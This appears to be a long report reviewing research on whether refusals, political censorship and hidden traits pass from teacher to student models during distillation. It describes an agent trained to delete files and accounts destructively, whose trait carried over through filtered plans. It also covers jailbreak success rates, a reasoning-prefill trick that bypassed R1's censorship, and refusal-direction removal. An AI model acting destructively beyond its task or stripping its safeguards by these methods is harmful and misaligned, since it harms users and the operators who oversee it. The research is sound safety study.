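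Refusal rates hardly differed. The largest fall was 4.5 percentage points, again for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and one distilled model refused more often than its counterpart. The share of harmful answers was lower in four of the six distilled models, though the distilled models were usually worse at explaining why a request was a problem or steering the user toward something better.

The Unicom researchers present these figures as safety before and after distillation, which is accurate for only one of the six models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. It started as a finished chat model. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues list base versions as the starting models for the other five. For those five, the figures compare two models trained separately from the same or a closely related base model, one by Alibaba or Meta and the other on R1's answers.

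Read that way, the result is evidence against the claim that refusals never carry over. Five base models trained on R1's answers refused nearly as often as the official chat versions, and R1's text is an obvious source of that behavior. The base models may have refused some of these questions before this training, which the Unicom researchers didn't test. The refusal questions concerned discrimination and "violation of values", so the result may not hold for requests about weapons or crime.

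The only true before-and-after comparison, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gave mixed results. The model's score for recognizing risky content fell from 87.4 to 82.6 percent. But its refusal rate rose from 52.5 to 55.1 percent, and its share of harmful answers halved to 3.5 percent.

### Teaching refusals on purpose

If refusals were lost only because the training data lacked them, adding them would fix the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that resists jailbreaks well, and used its replies to train three chat models that already had safety training. They then tested these models with 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge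 the answers.

All three students became easier to jailbreak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspected that some of o1-mini's replies caused this. Another model classified 57 percent of the replies as simple refusals and 33 percent as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A balanced answer about a controversial historical event is one example. The researchers removed the boundary replies and trained the students again.

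| Student | Successful jailbreaks, original model | After all of o1-mini's replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

With simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. Gemma improved on its first result but was still more than twice as easy to jailbreak as the original model. The small rise for Llama in the middle column may be chance, since it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers repeated the training. The rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted.

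A student model can learn to refuse from a commercial teacher's text, but it may learn the wrong behavior from the teacher's subtler answers. The retest doesn't fully isolate the cause, because removing the boundary replies also made the training set much smaller, and less training may itself do less damage.

Other safety datasets show a similar split. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making reasoning models safer, including training on SafeChain and STAR-1, two datasets of safe answers and reasoning written by larger teacher models. Training on SafeChain raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers on the StrongREJECT test from 8 to 41 percent. Training on STAR-1, which keeps only the best 1,000 examples, lowered the rate from 8 to 6 percent. The choice of examples can therefore determine whether a student model becomes safer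 or more dangerous, even when the dataset is meant to teach safety.

o1-mini's students were also tested in Swahili and Javanese, which were not in their training data. Before training, the Qwen model often gave garbled or irrelevant replies in those languages. Afterwards, such replies fell by about 10 percentage points and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount, apparently because the model had become fluent enough to give harmful answers. The Llama model, however, became slightly safer in both languages. Developers who adapt a foreign model to a language it knows poorly could likewise enable it to carry out harmful requests that it was previously too confused to complete.

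### How refusals are lost

The simplest explanation is that the data contained no refusals, so training never rewarded the student model for refusing. This fits the medical experiment but can't explain why a model that already refused would stop.

To weaken a chat model's refusals, training has to overwrite part of what produces them. Harmful and harmless prompts produce measurably different patterns of activity inside the model. Researchers call the difference between the average patterns the refusal direction, and adding it to the model's activity makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Suppose a developer trains the model on thousands of requests, each followed immediately by a helpful answer. Every example makes a helpful opening a little more likely after any request in that format. This training changes weights that also produce the refusal direction, so the model can become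 worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It then starts to answer some prompts that it would once have declined.

Budathoki and colleagues found signs of this. Distillation with chat markers moved the student's refusal direction away from the original and made harmful prompts less distinct from harmless ones. Plain-text distillation, which did less harm to refusals, mostly preserved both the direction and the distinction. Overwriting also affects other abilities. The students that Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained on o1-mini's replies got worse at school mathematics. Gemma's accuracy, for example, fell from 61 to 53 percent.

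Refusals may be especially easy to overwrite because safety training usually changes the weights only slightly. Later training can undo those changes without affecting much else.

A student can also learn the wording of a refusal without learning when to use it. The training data includes the teacher's refusals but not how the teacher decides to refuse, so the student may learn to refuse based on superficial features of the prompts and then answer a harmful request that is worded differently. Boundary replies, in which the teacher discusses a dangerous subject where it can do so safely, carry a similar risk because the student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning when it is safe.

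One way to help refusals carry over is to teach the student the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. In deliberative alignment, a teacher reads a written safety policy, works out how it applies to a request, and writes its reasoning and answer. The developer then trains the student on the request, reasoning and answer, without the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers and six students of up to 14 billion parameters. The larger teachers wrote fewer harmful answers, but they did not reliably produce safer students.

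The students' safety was also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, and many prompts that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. Answers tended to be unsafe when the student's internal activity was still close to that of its starting model. By picking the answer that differed most from the starting model, the researchers cut successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent, depending on the test. Training had evidently added new reasoning without replacing the starting model's old behavior.

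Finally, a student model can copy its teacher's faults, as the medical student model may have done. This can happen even with training data that looks clean. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students learned unsafe behaviors from filtered examples, a case of subliminal learning.

### Training on the student's own answers

In all the experiments described so far, the student learned from text it had not written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. If the student begins to comply with a harmful request, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. Ordinary distillation might not cover that harmful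 opening, because a safe teacher might never write it.

For one answer, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$\sum_{l} \sum_{v} p_l(v) \, \log \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

The index $l$ runs over the positions in the student's answer and $v$ over the possible next tokens. The student gives token $v$ the probability $p_l(v)$ at position $l$, and the teacher gives it $q_l(v)$. For example, a harmful answer might reach a point where only two tokens are possible, one that continues the instructions and one that breaks off. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is 1.76. If the student moves to 0.5 for each, the penalty drops to 0.51, and it reaches zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

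Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used this method with SafeLM as the teacher and SmolLM2 as the student. Both models have 1.7 billion parameters. SafeLM's developers built safety into its pretraining text, for example by rewriting unsafe web pages as refusals or educational articles, and its safety survives later fine-tuning unusually well. SmolLM2 is a base model with ordinary pretraining. After the safety training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and measured the average success of attacks before and after this fine-tuning.

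| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Student, safety training without a teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student, SafeLM as teacher, SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student, SafeLM as teacher, student's own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student, ordinary safety-trained teacher, student's own answers | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| SafeLM with safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% |

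Before the mathematics training, the student that had learned from SafeLM's answers looked almost as safe as the one that had learned from its own answers, and the difference appeared only afterwards. A developer who tested the first student before that training would not have known that harmless fine-tuning would undo most of its safety. This matters for national models because local developers routinely train finished models further.

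Every student also received ordinary safety examples, so the results don't show that distillation alone produced the refusals. On-policy distillation made the refusals more durable, but only when the teacher's own safety was durable. The benefit was smaller for Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters. After the mathematics training, attacks on them succeeded about 12 percent of the time, compared with 19 and 17 percent for the same models without the teacher. Shang and colleagues also tested the smaller student with harmful examples mixed into the later training. The advantage had disappeared by the time these made up a fifth of the data.

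A developer may not need an outside teacher. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a copy of the student, which caused the copy to refuse everything. They used this copy to score the student's answers to just 100 harmful prompts, and restricted the training to the 50 tokens most closely tied to refusing. Average attack success fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no loss of general ability, but only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

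Lee, Park and colleagues used a simpler method. They told a reasoning model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the replies that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model on them without the warning. On HarmBench, the share of harmful answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 53 to 29 percent, while its reasoning scores stayed nearly the same. The model could evidently recognize many harmful requests that it had been answering. Refusals that seem to have disappeared may therefore be fairly easy to recover, at least in part.

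Whether a developer can use these methods depends on its access to the teacher model. Shang and colleagues' version needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that distill Claude through a paid service do not receive. They could have Claude grade their student's answers instead, but a grade carries much less information. Developers who build on open weights can compute the probabilities themselves. T-Bank, for example, could in principle use the original Qwen3-32B as a teacher while training its Russian version, to preserve the Alibaba refusals it wanted.

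### How far the experiments reach

The controlled studies used student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated their work with models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, the jailbreak success rate rose by 8.4 percentage points for Llama 2, 6.8 for Gemma 3 and 0.9 for Qwen3. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size, but it isn't safe to assume that this pattern holds for a model about 50 times the size.

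The experiments also used little training. Those with harmless data used 15,000 to 25,000 examples, whereas Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges with Alibaba alone. Several studies used LoRA, which in the o1-mini experiment trained only about 0.5 percent of the parameters. LoRA itself probably wasn't the cause, because training all of Gemma's parameters gave nearly the same jailbreak success rate (19.8 percent, compared with 21.6 percent with LoRA). Heavier training could overwrite more of a student's refusals, but a company training at that scale can also add its own safety training afterwards, which most of these experiments left out. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled models on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and reasoning, refusal rates rose by 17.6 points.

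The evidence is also limited because Claude was the teacher only in the chemistry experiment, where the student had no refusals to begin with. No published experiment has measured a large base model's refusals before and after training it on Claude's coding and reasoning answers. Such an experiment would directly test Anthropic's claim, and Anthropic is in a good position to run it.

Other models also judged nearly all the safety scores' underlying answers. In the o1-mini study, people marked 136 of 300 sampled answers as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. The totals are close, but people and GPT-4o may have disagreed about individual answers. The researchers also had a Claude model judge the Llama student's answers, and the unsafe rate it found differed from GPT-4o's by 1.9 points, more than the 1.4-point rise measured for that student. The large effects, such as Gemma's, are much bigger than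 this difference between judges. Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama Guard both to select the training examples and to judge the finished students, so a student could score well by learning the kinds of harmful answer that Llama Guard misses.

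## Experiments on whether political constraints and hidden traits carry over

Further training often weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. With political constraints, the worry is instead that an American model, which has few of them, might acquire some by being trained to imitate a Chinese one.

Two tests of whether political constraints carry over had opposite results. In July 2026 CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained an American model with a DeepSeek model as the teacher and found no trace of DeepSeek's political behavior in it. In 2025 other researchers found that a Llama model DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers refused to discuss Taiwan, human rights and other subjects that the original Llama discussed freely.

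### CTGT's finance model

CTGT wanted a model that could do financial calculations, such as pricing options. Its student was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and its teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash. To separate political constraints from general caution, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned China and the other a similar subject elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor, both of which happened under Communist rule. A model that avoids talking about famines in general would treat the two alike. Four language models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948).

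CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, published the results under the username cgorlla in a forum post titled *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45.45 points, about seven standard deviations from chance. Every student stayed within one point of its starting model. In an example from Semafor, which first reported the study, DeepSeek was asked about Uyghur detention camps and claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student described evidence of "internment-type facilities".

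However, DeepSeek had little opportunity to influence the student's politics. CTGT says none of the training material touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and it counted only 220 training prompts, 176 examples that the student had written itself and 181 finished answers. Where the model's reasoning went wrong, CTGT gave it a hint and trained it on only the next 100 tokens. Gorlla does not report how much finance the student learned from DeepSeek. The benchmark score in the post, 83.61 percent, belongs to a version that learned from GPT-OSS-120B itself. If the DeepSeek-taught student changed very little overall, its unchanged politics would be weak evidence about whether political constraints carry over.

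CTGT has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models to businesses, and Gorlla told Semafor that financial firms hesitate to use models built on Chinese releases, partly because they fear inherited censorship. Evidence that censorship isn't inherited could widen CTGT's market, although the models it sells now don't use Chinese ones. CTGT published its questions, scoring rules and code, so other researchers can repeat the test.

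### DeepSeek's Llama model

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. They wrote the start of a reply in which the model lists its forbidden topics, then let the model continue. For each topic it named, the model wrote six requests for help and then answered them. The researchers counted a topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time, and used those topics to prompt further lists.

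Both DeepSeek's version and plain Llama refused requests about subjects such as weapons and human trafficking, but they differed on Chinese politics. DeepSeek's version refused topics in every politically sensitive category the researchers compared, including Taiwan, protests and COVID-19, while plain Llama answered in all of them. Asking DeepSeek's version directly for its forbidden topics did not reveal these political refusals.

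Models that learn from R1 normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but in a balanced sample of 300 replies, this model skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of refusals. Rager and colleagues take this as a sign that it had memorized replies in line with Communist Party positions. But the model also skipped its reasoning before some short, harmless answers, so skipping alone doesn't prove censorship. When the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Their method also can't show whether DeepSeek trained the refusals deliberately or the model generalized them from other data.

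### Censorship in R1 and its students

R1 did have political constraints to pass on. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, discarded any that American models treated as harmful, and kept 10,030 that R1 censored. About 97 percent of R1's replies to these were stock statements favorable to China, and the rest were refusals. The censorship is in R1's downloadable weights, not only in DeepSeek's service filters.

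Since the researchers had kept only the questions that R1 censored, they ran a separate test to measure how often it censors. They wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories and 20 of the 30 questions about the Great Leap Forward. When the researchers translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese but only 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

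By contrast, the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the 10,030 questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the lowest rate, censoring about 15 questions. Rager and colleagues had found refusals across Chinese politics in the same model.

The two results are unlikely to both be right if the model ran the same way in each study, and the details suggest that the set-ups differed. In the tests by Naseh and colleagues, the Llama model wrote some reasoning before every one of its few censored replies. In the other study, it skipped its reasoning before almost every refusal. Naseh and colleagues also bypassed R1's own censorship on 97.86 percent of the questions by starting its reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking". If their software prompted the distilled models to reason, it could have hidden refusals that appear when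 the model goes straight to an answer. This is a guess, but a tester could check it by running the model with and without such a prompt.

Other technical choices, such as compression, can matter just as much. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version of the 70-billion-parameter model trained to remove its censorship. Rager and colleagues found that this version refused ten groups of topics when compressed to 8 bits per parameter, but none of them when uncompressed. A developer who tests only the uncompressed model and releases a compressed one could therefore miss constraints that users will encounter.

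The simplest explanation for the refusals in DeepSeek's Llama model is that its training data included R1's refusals. DeepSeek hasn't published the 800,000 examples, but one of its distilled models responded to a question about Tiananmen Square by identifying itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refusing in R1's exact stock wording. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that the data included some censored answers.

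To test how many censored answers it would take to pass on the censorship, the researchers also added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science stayed close to those of a student trained without the censored answers, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the change. The censorship also spread to other topics related to China.

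With only ten added answers, the student censored 82 percent of the Taiwan questions when the answers were R1's usual stock statements, and 98.5 percent when the researchers replaced each answer with the same refusal. Censorship seems to be easier to learn from a single repeated sentence.

Training on slanted text can shift a model's answers even without a teacher model. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 13B, which researchers chose because its training data contained almost no Chinese state media. After they trained it on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time.

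### Subliminal learning

A student model can also acquire a trait from data that never mentions it, which Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that owls were its favorite animal and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those numbers, it also came to prefer owls. The effect persisted after they filtered out references to the trait, and misaligned behavior could be passed on in the same way. But Scientific American reports that the transfer worked only when the two networks were very similar, for example when both were fine-tuned versions of one base model.

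Cloud and colleagues supported the experiments with a theoretical result, and a simplified version shows why the starting model matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and that training moves the teacher a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $d$, which gives it the trait. Now give both models an unrelated prompt. The matrix $J$ records how much each number in the model's output changes when each parameter changes. For a small move, the teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon J d$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

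$$\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J d$$

Multiplying this by $d$ shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

$$d^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J d \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If $d$ is the direction in which the trait grows fastest, the student's trait grows or stays the same.

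For example, suppose the teacher and student start as copies of a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both set to zero. The model's answer to a number puzzle is $a+b$, and its preference for owls is $a$. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves it to $a=1$ and $b=0$, which changes its puzzle answer to 1. The student is then trained to give the same answer. Since both parameters affect the answer equally, both rise to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls, even though its training data never mentioned them. In a student with a different starting point, the parameters would have different roles. If its preference for owls were $a-b$, the same training would leave that preference at zero.

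The argument covers only small steps from a shared starting model. It neither guarantees nor rules out transfer between models that start from different weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that instructing the teacher to prefer owls has much the same effect as adding a single fixed pattern to its internal activity, and that this pattern accounts for what the student learns. The refusal direction is another such pattern, which suggests that refusals could pass between models in the same way.

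Inspecting the training text offers little protection. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) shows that a teacher model can pass on a preference by paraphrasing unrelated sentences. The effect was about as large when the sentences contradicted the preference.

### How much weakened safety gets through

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher model's weakened refusals of harmful requests carry over to a student. They weakened the teacher's refusals by subtracting the refusal direction from its internal activity, then had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on those answers and gave it 100 harmful requests. They trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

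The researchers then calculated the share of the teacher's lost safety that the student also lost:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's unsafe rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's unsafe rate} - \text{original teacher's unsafe rate}}$$

A value of 0 means none of the damage carried over, and 1 means all of it did. For the most heavily weakened Qwen 2.5 teacher, the value is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61.

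| Strength of weakening | Llama 2 teacher unsafe | Llama 2 student unsafe | Share carried over | Qwen 2.5 teacher unsafe | Qwen 2.5 student unsafe | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | none | 23% | 12% | 32% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 7% | 59% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 25% | 83% | 41% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 32% | 92% | 60% | 61% |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher was almost completely unsafe, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training was stronger. They didn't test whether disturbing the teacher in a random direction would do similar damage, so some of the effect may come from a disturbed teacher writing worse text. About a fifth of the outputs from the most heavily weakened Llama teacher were garbled, though none of the Qwen teacher's were.

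Hidden traits can also affect what a model does. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The agent then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that matched any of 25 patterns, including "delete", "wipe" and "purge", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

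On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Part of this increase came from the format of the plans, which taught the student to act without investigating first. A control student, whose teacher had trained on the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action 6.9 percent of the time. In a simulated environment where the agents could investigate first, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9 percent of its attempts, compared with 11.2 percent for the control student and 6.4 percent for the original model.

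The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs with different random seeds gave destructive rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent. Using another language model to inspect the filtered plans didn't help, as it removed only one plan in 1,200. The filter had removed between 39 and 84 percent of the destructive teacher's plans, and Dang, Xie and Younis suspect that the selection of surviving prompts may itself carry information about the teacher. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy something.

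### Traits that cross between model families

CTGT expected its result partly because DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different starting models. But several 2026 experiments found that traits, including the one CTGT was looking for, passed between models that also had different starting models.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 general prompts like those the Allen Institute used to fine-tune Olmo 3. An automated classifier flagged only four exchanges as sensitive for China. Conmy removed them and trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on the rest. Another model then checked answers to 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Qwen actively denied about 44 percent of the documented facts, Llama with this training about 35 percent, and Llama without it about 1 percent.

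The experiment is informal, and an untrained base model is an imperfect comparison because it doesn't reliably answer questions. Conmy also reports that early follow-up work by other researchers suggests general political content in the data may explain the effect. The classifier would have missed political content that didn't mention China. Even so, removing the obvious examples may not be enough. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from Google's Gemma 3, the student's rate of denial dropped to about 5 percent. With Qwen's answers to the same questions, it rose to 48 percent.

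Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar pattern in Gemini models. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had different starting weights. Like its teacher, the student often doubted that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates made almost no difference, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with ones from Olmo's training data removed the behavior.

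One explanation is that the student infers what kind of assistant would have written the answers and adopts the rest of that assistant's character. Qwen's ordinary answers might then suggest a Chinese assistant, and the student would adopt the politics expected of one. Students sometimes take on a teacher's identity. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a version of Olmo fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers named OpenAI as its employer in seven of eight replies to one question, though answers from DeepSeek-V3 had little effect. But a student can pick up a teacher's traits without identifying as the teacher. Conmy trained a Qwen model on answers from Gemma 3, which often gives despondent replies when users criticize it. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but its replies were just as despondent.

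In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran the most carefully controlled test across model families. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people to meet its goals and another to avoid such harm. Both copies then answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained student models on each copy's answers and tested them in workplace scenarios where meeting a goal would risk hurting someone. IBM's Granite 4.1 avoided harm in 52 percent of scenarios after training on answers from the harm-avoiding copy and in 28 percent after training on answers from the harm-accepting copy.

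About 2 percent of the tokens accounted for much of this difference. At these positions, the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the gap. When the teachers were built from a Mistral model, however, the Granite students hardly differed.

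The students showed no consistent difference in refusing harmful requests. Tang and Yen's two teachers didn't differ significantly in their refusals either, so this result doesn't show that refusals fail to carry over between model families.

### What explains the conflict

The coverage of the training data is a better explanation than a shared starting model for why CTGT and Rager and colleagues got different results. CTGT used a small set of finance problems, while DeepSeek used a broad collection of R1's answers that probably included some of its political refusals. A shared starting model can't explain the difference because neither GPT-OSS nor Llama started from DeepSeek's weights. The table groups the main experiments by whether the two models shared a starting model and whether the training data covered the sensitive subject.

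| | Different starting models | Same starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Data covers the sensitive subject | Political constraints carry over (Naseh and colleagues on Taiwan, Conmy with added questions about China) | Not tested for politics |
| Data avoids the subject | No transfer (CTGT), substantial transfer (Conmy) | No clear result for politics (Conmy, whose student was already censored), but weakened harm refusals partly carry over (König and colleagues) |

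Whether censorship carries over may depend on the proportion of sensitive examples as well as their presence. They made up about 3 percent of the data in both the test with 30 Taiwan answers and Conmy's test with 660 questions about China. If only a few hundred of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were political refusals, the share would be far smaller, and weak or inconsistent censorship in the distilled models would not be surprising.

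Neither condition explains why CTGT and Conmy disagree, since in both experiments the student and teacher had different starting models and the data avoided China. Conmy used 20,000 exchanges on general subjects, while CTGT apparently used a few hundred on finance. Conmy's student was a small base model without settled answers, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had already been through OpenAI's training. Qwen's political slant may also transfer more easily than DeepSeek's. The existing experiments can't separate these explanations, but the amount and breadth of the data seem the most likely reasons.

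Transfer probably also depends on the kind of behavior. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared broad traits with refusals that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Students trained on the teacher's text picked up the broad traits but few of the triggered refusals, while students trained to match the teacher's probabilities picked up considerably more of the refusals. Dang, Xie and Younis likewise found no transfer when their teacher was destructive only after a trigger phrase, though that teacher had learned the behavior weakly.

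A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square resembles a triggered refusal because it appears only when someone raises the subject. A general habit of presenting the Chinese government favorably could affect many more answers. Soft censorship like this may therefore carry over through ordinary text more easily than hard censorship, which would fit Conmy's finding that the student denied facts. A developer whose teacher is an open-weight Chinese model can also train on the teacher's probabilities, and may then copy more of its refusals than from text alone.

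### Combinations without a clear test

None of the experiments clearly tests whether political constraints carry over when the teacher and student share a starting model. Conmy used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and its base version as the student, but the base version already showed considerable Chinese censorship before distillation, which made the results hard to interpret. Researchers could avoid this problem by adapting the method of König and colleagues. They would train one copy of Llama to avoid a political subject, have it answer harmless questions, and train a fresh copy on the answers. Comparing that student with one from another model family would show how much the shared starting model adds. The result would be relevant to any developer who starts from Qwen's weights and also trains on another Qwen model's answers.

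CTGT plans to use a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen. If the teacher is DeepSeek again, the teacher and student will still have different starting models, and the student may already have political constraints, as Conmy's Qwen student did. Starting from a base version therefore doesn't guarantee a politically neutral model, even if it avoids most of the original developer's later safety training.

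The experiments also did not include a large American student model trained on hundreds of thousands of general answers from a Chinese model, with all political content removed. Such a test would show whether CTGT's result holds at a scale closer to that of DeepSeek's own distillation.

The reverse direction, with a Chinese student and an American teacher, is also untested. None of these studies measures a censored Chinese model's political constraints before and after training it on Claude's coding answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so it might weaken political refusals too. A Chinese developer would then have to restore them.

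## Safety tests of the models that were released

In April 2026, Yong and colleagues published an independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They found the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused fewer requests related to weapons. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's answers and has predicted that models built this way will copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

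The finding fits that prediction, but it would fit equally well if Moonshot had never used Claude and had simply put little effort into safety training. Unlike laboratory experiments, tests of released models cover the models people can download, but they compare products that differ in many ways.

### Chinese models

Most of the government evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

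The US government has a stake in this result, and in the same announcement the Commerce Secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Service filters could account for some of the safety gap between DeepSeek's models and the US ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights, not through the developers' services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the other three. Those three may have had filters that DeepSeek's models lacked.

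The result for gpt-oss would help settle this. If the 8 percent is an equal average of all four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Unless CAISI added a filter to it, gpt-oss had only its own training to protect it, and it still resisted the jailbreak far better than R1-0528.

Without a jailbreak, R1 looks much less unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from Stanford University safety tests, where 1 is the best possible result. The average covers five tests, including one for social bias and one for refusing harmless requests.

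| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

R1 did well on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of plainly dangerous requests, but badly on HarmBench. DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to questions about copyright. Grok-4, from the American company xAI, scored lower than R1 on both tests. HarmBench scores also differ more among the American models than between R1 and Gemini, so the developer's country is a poor predictor of these scores.

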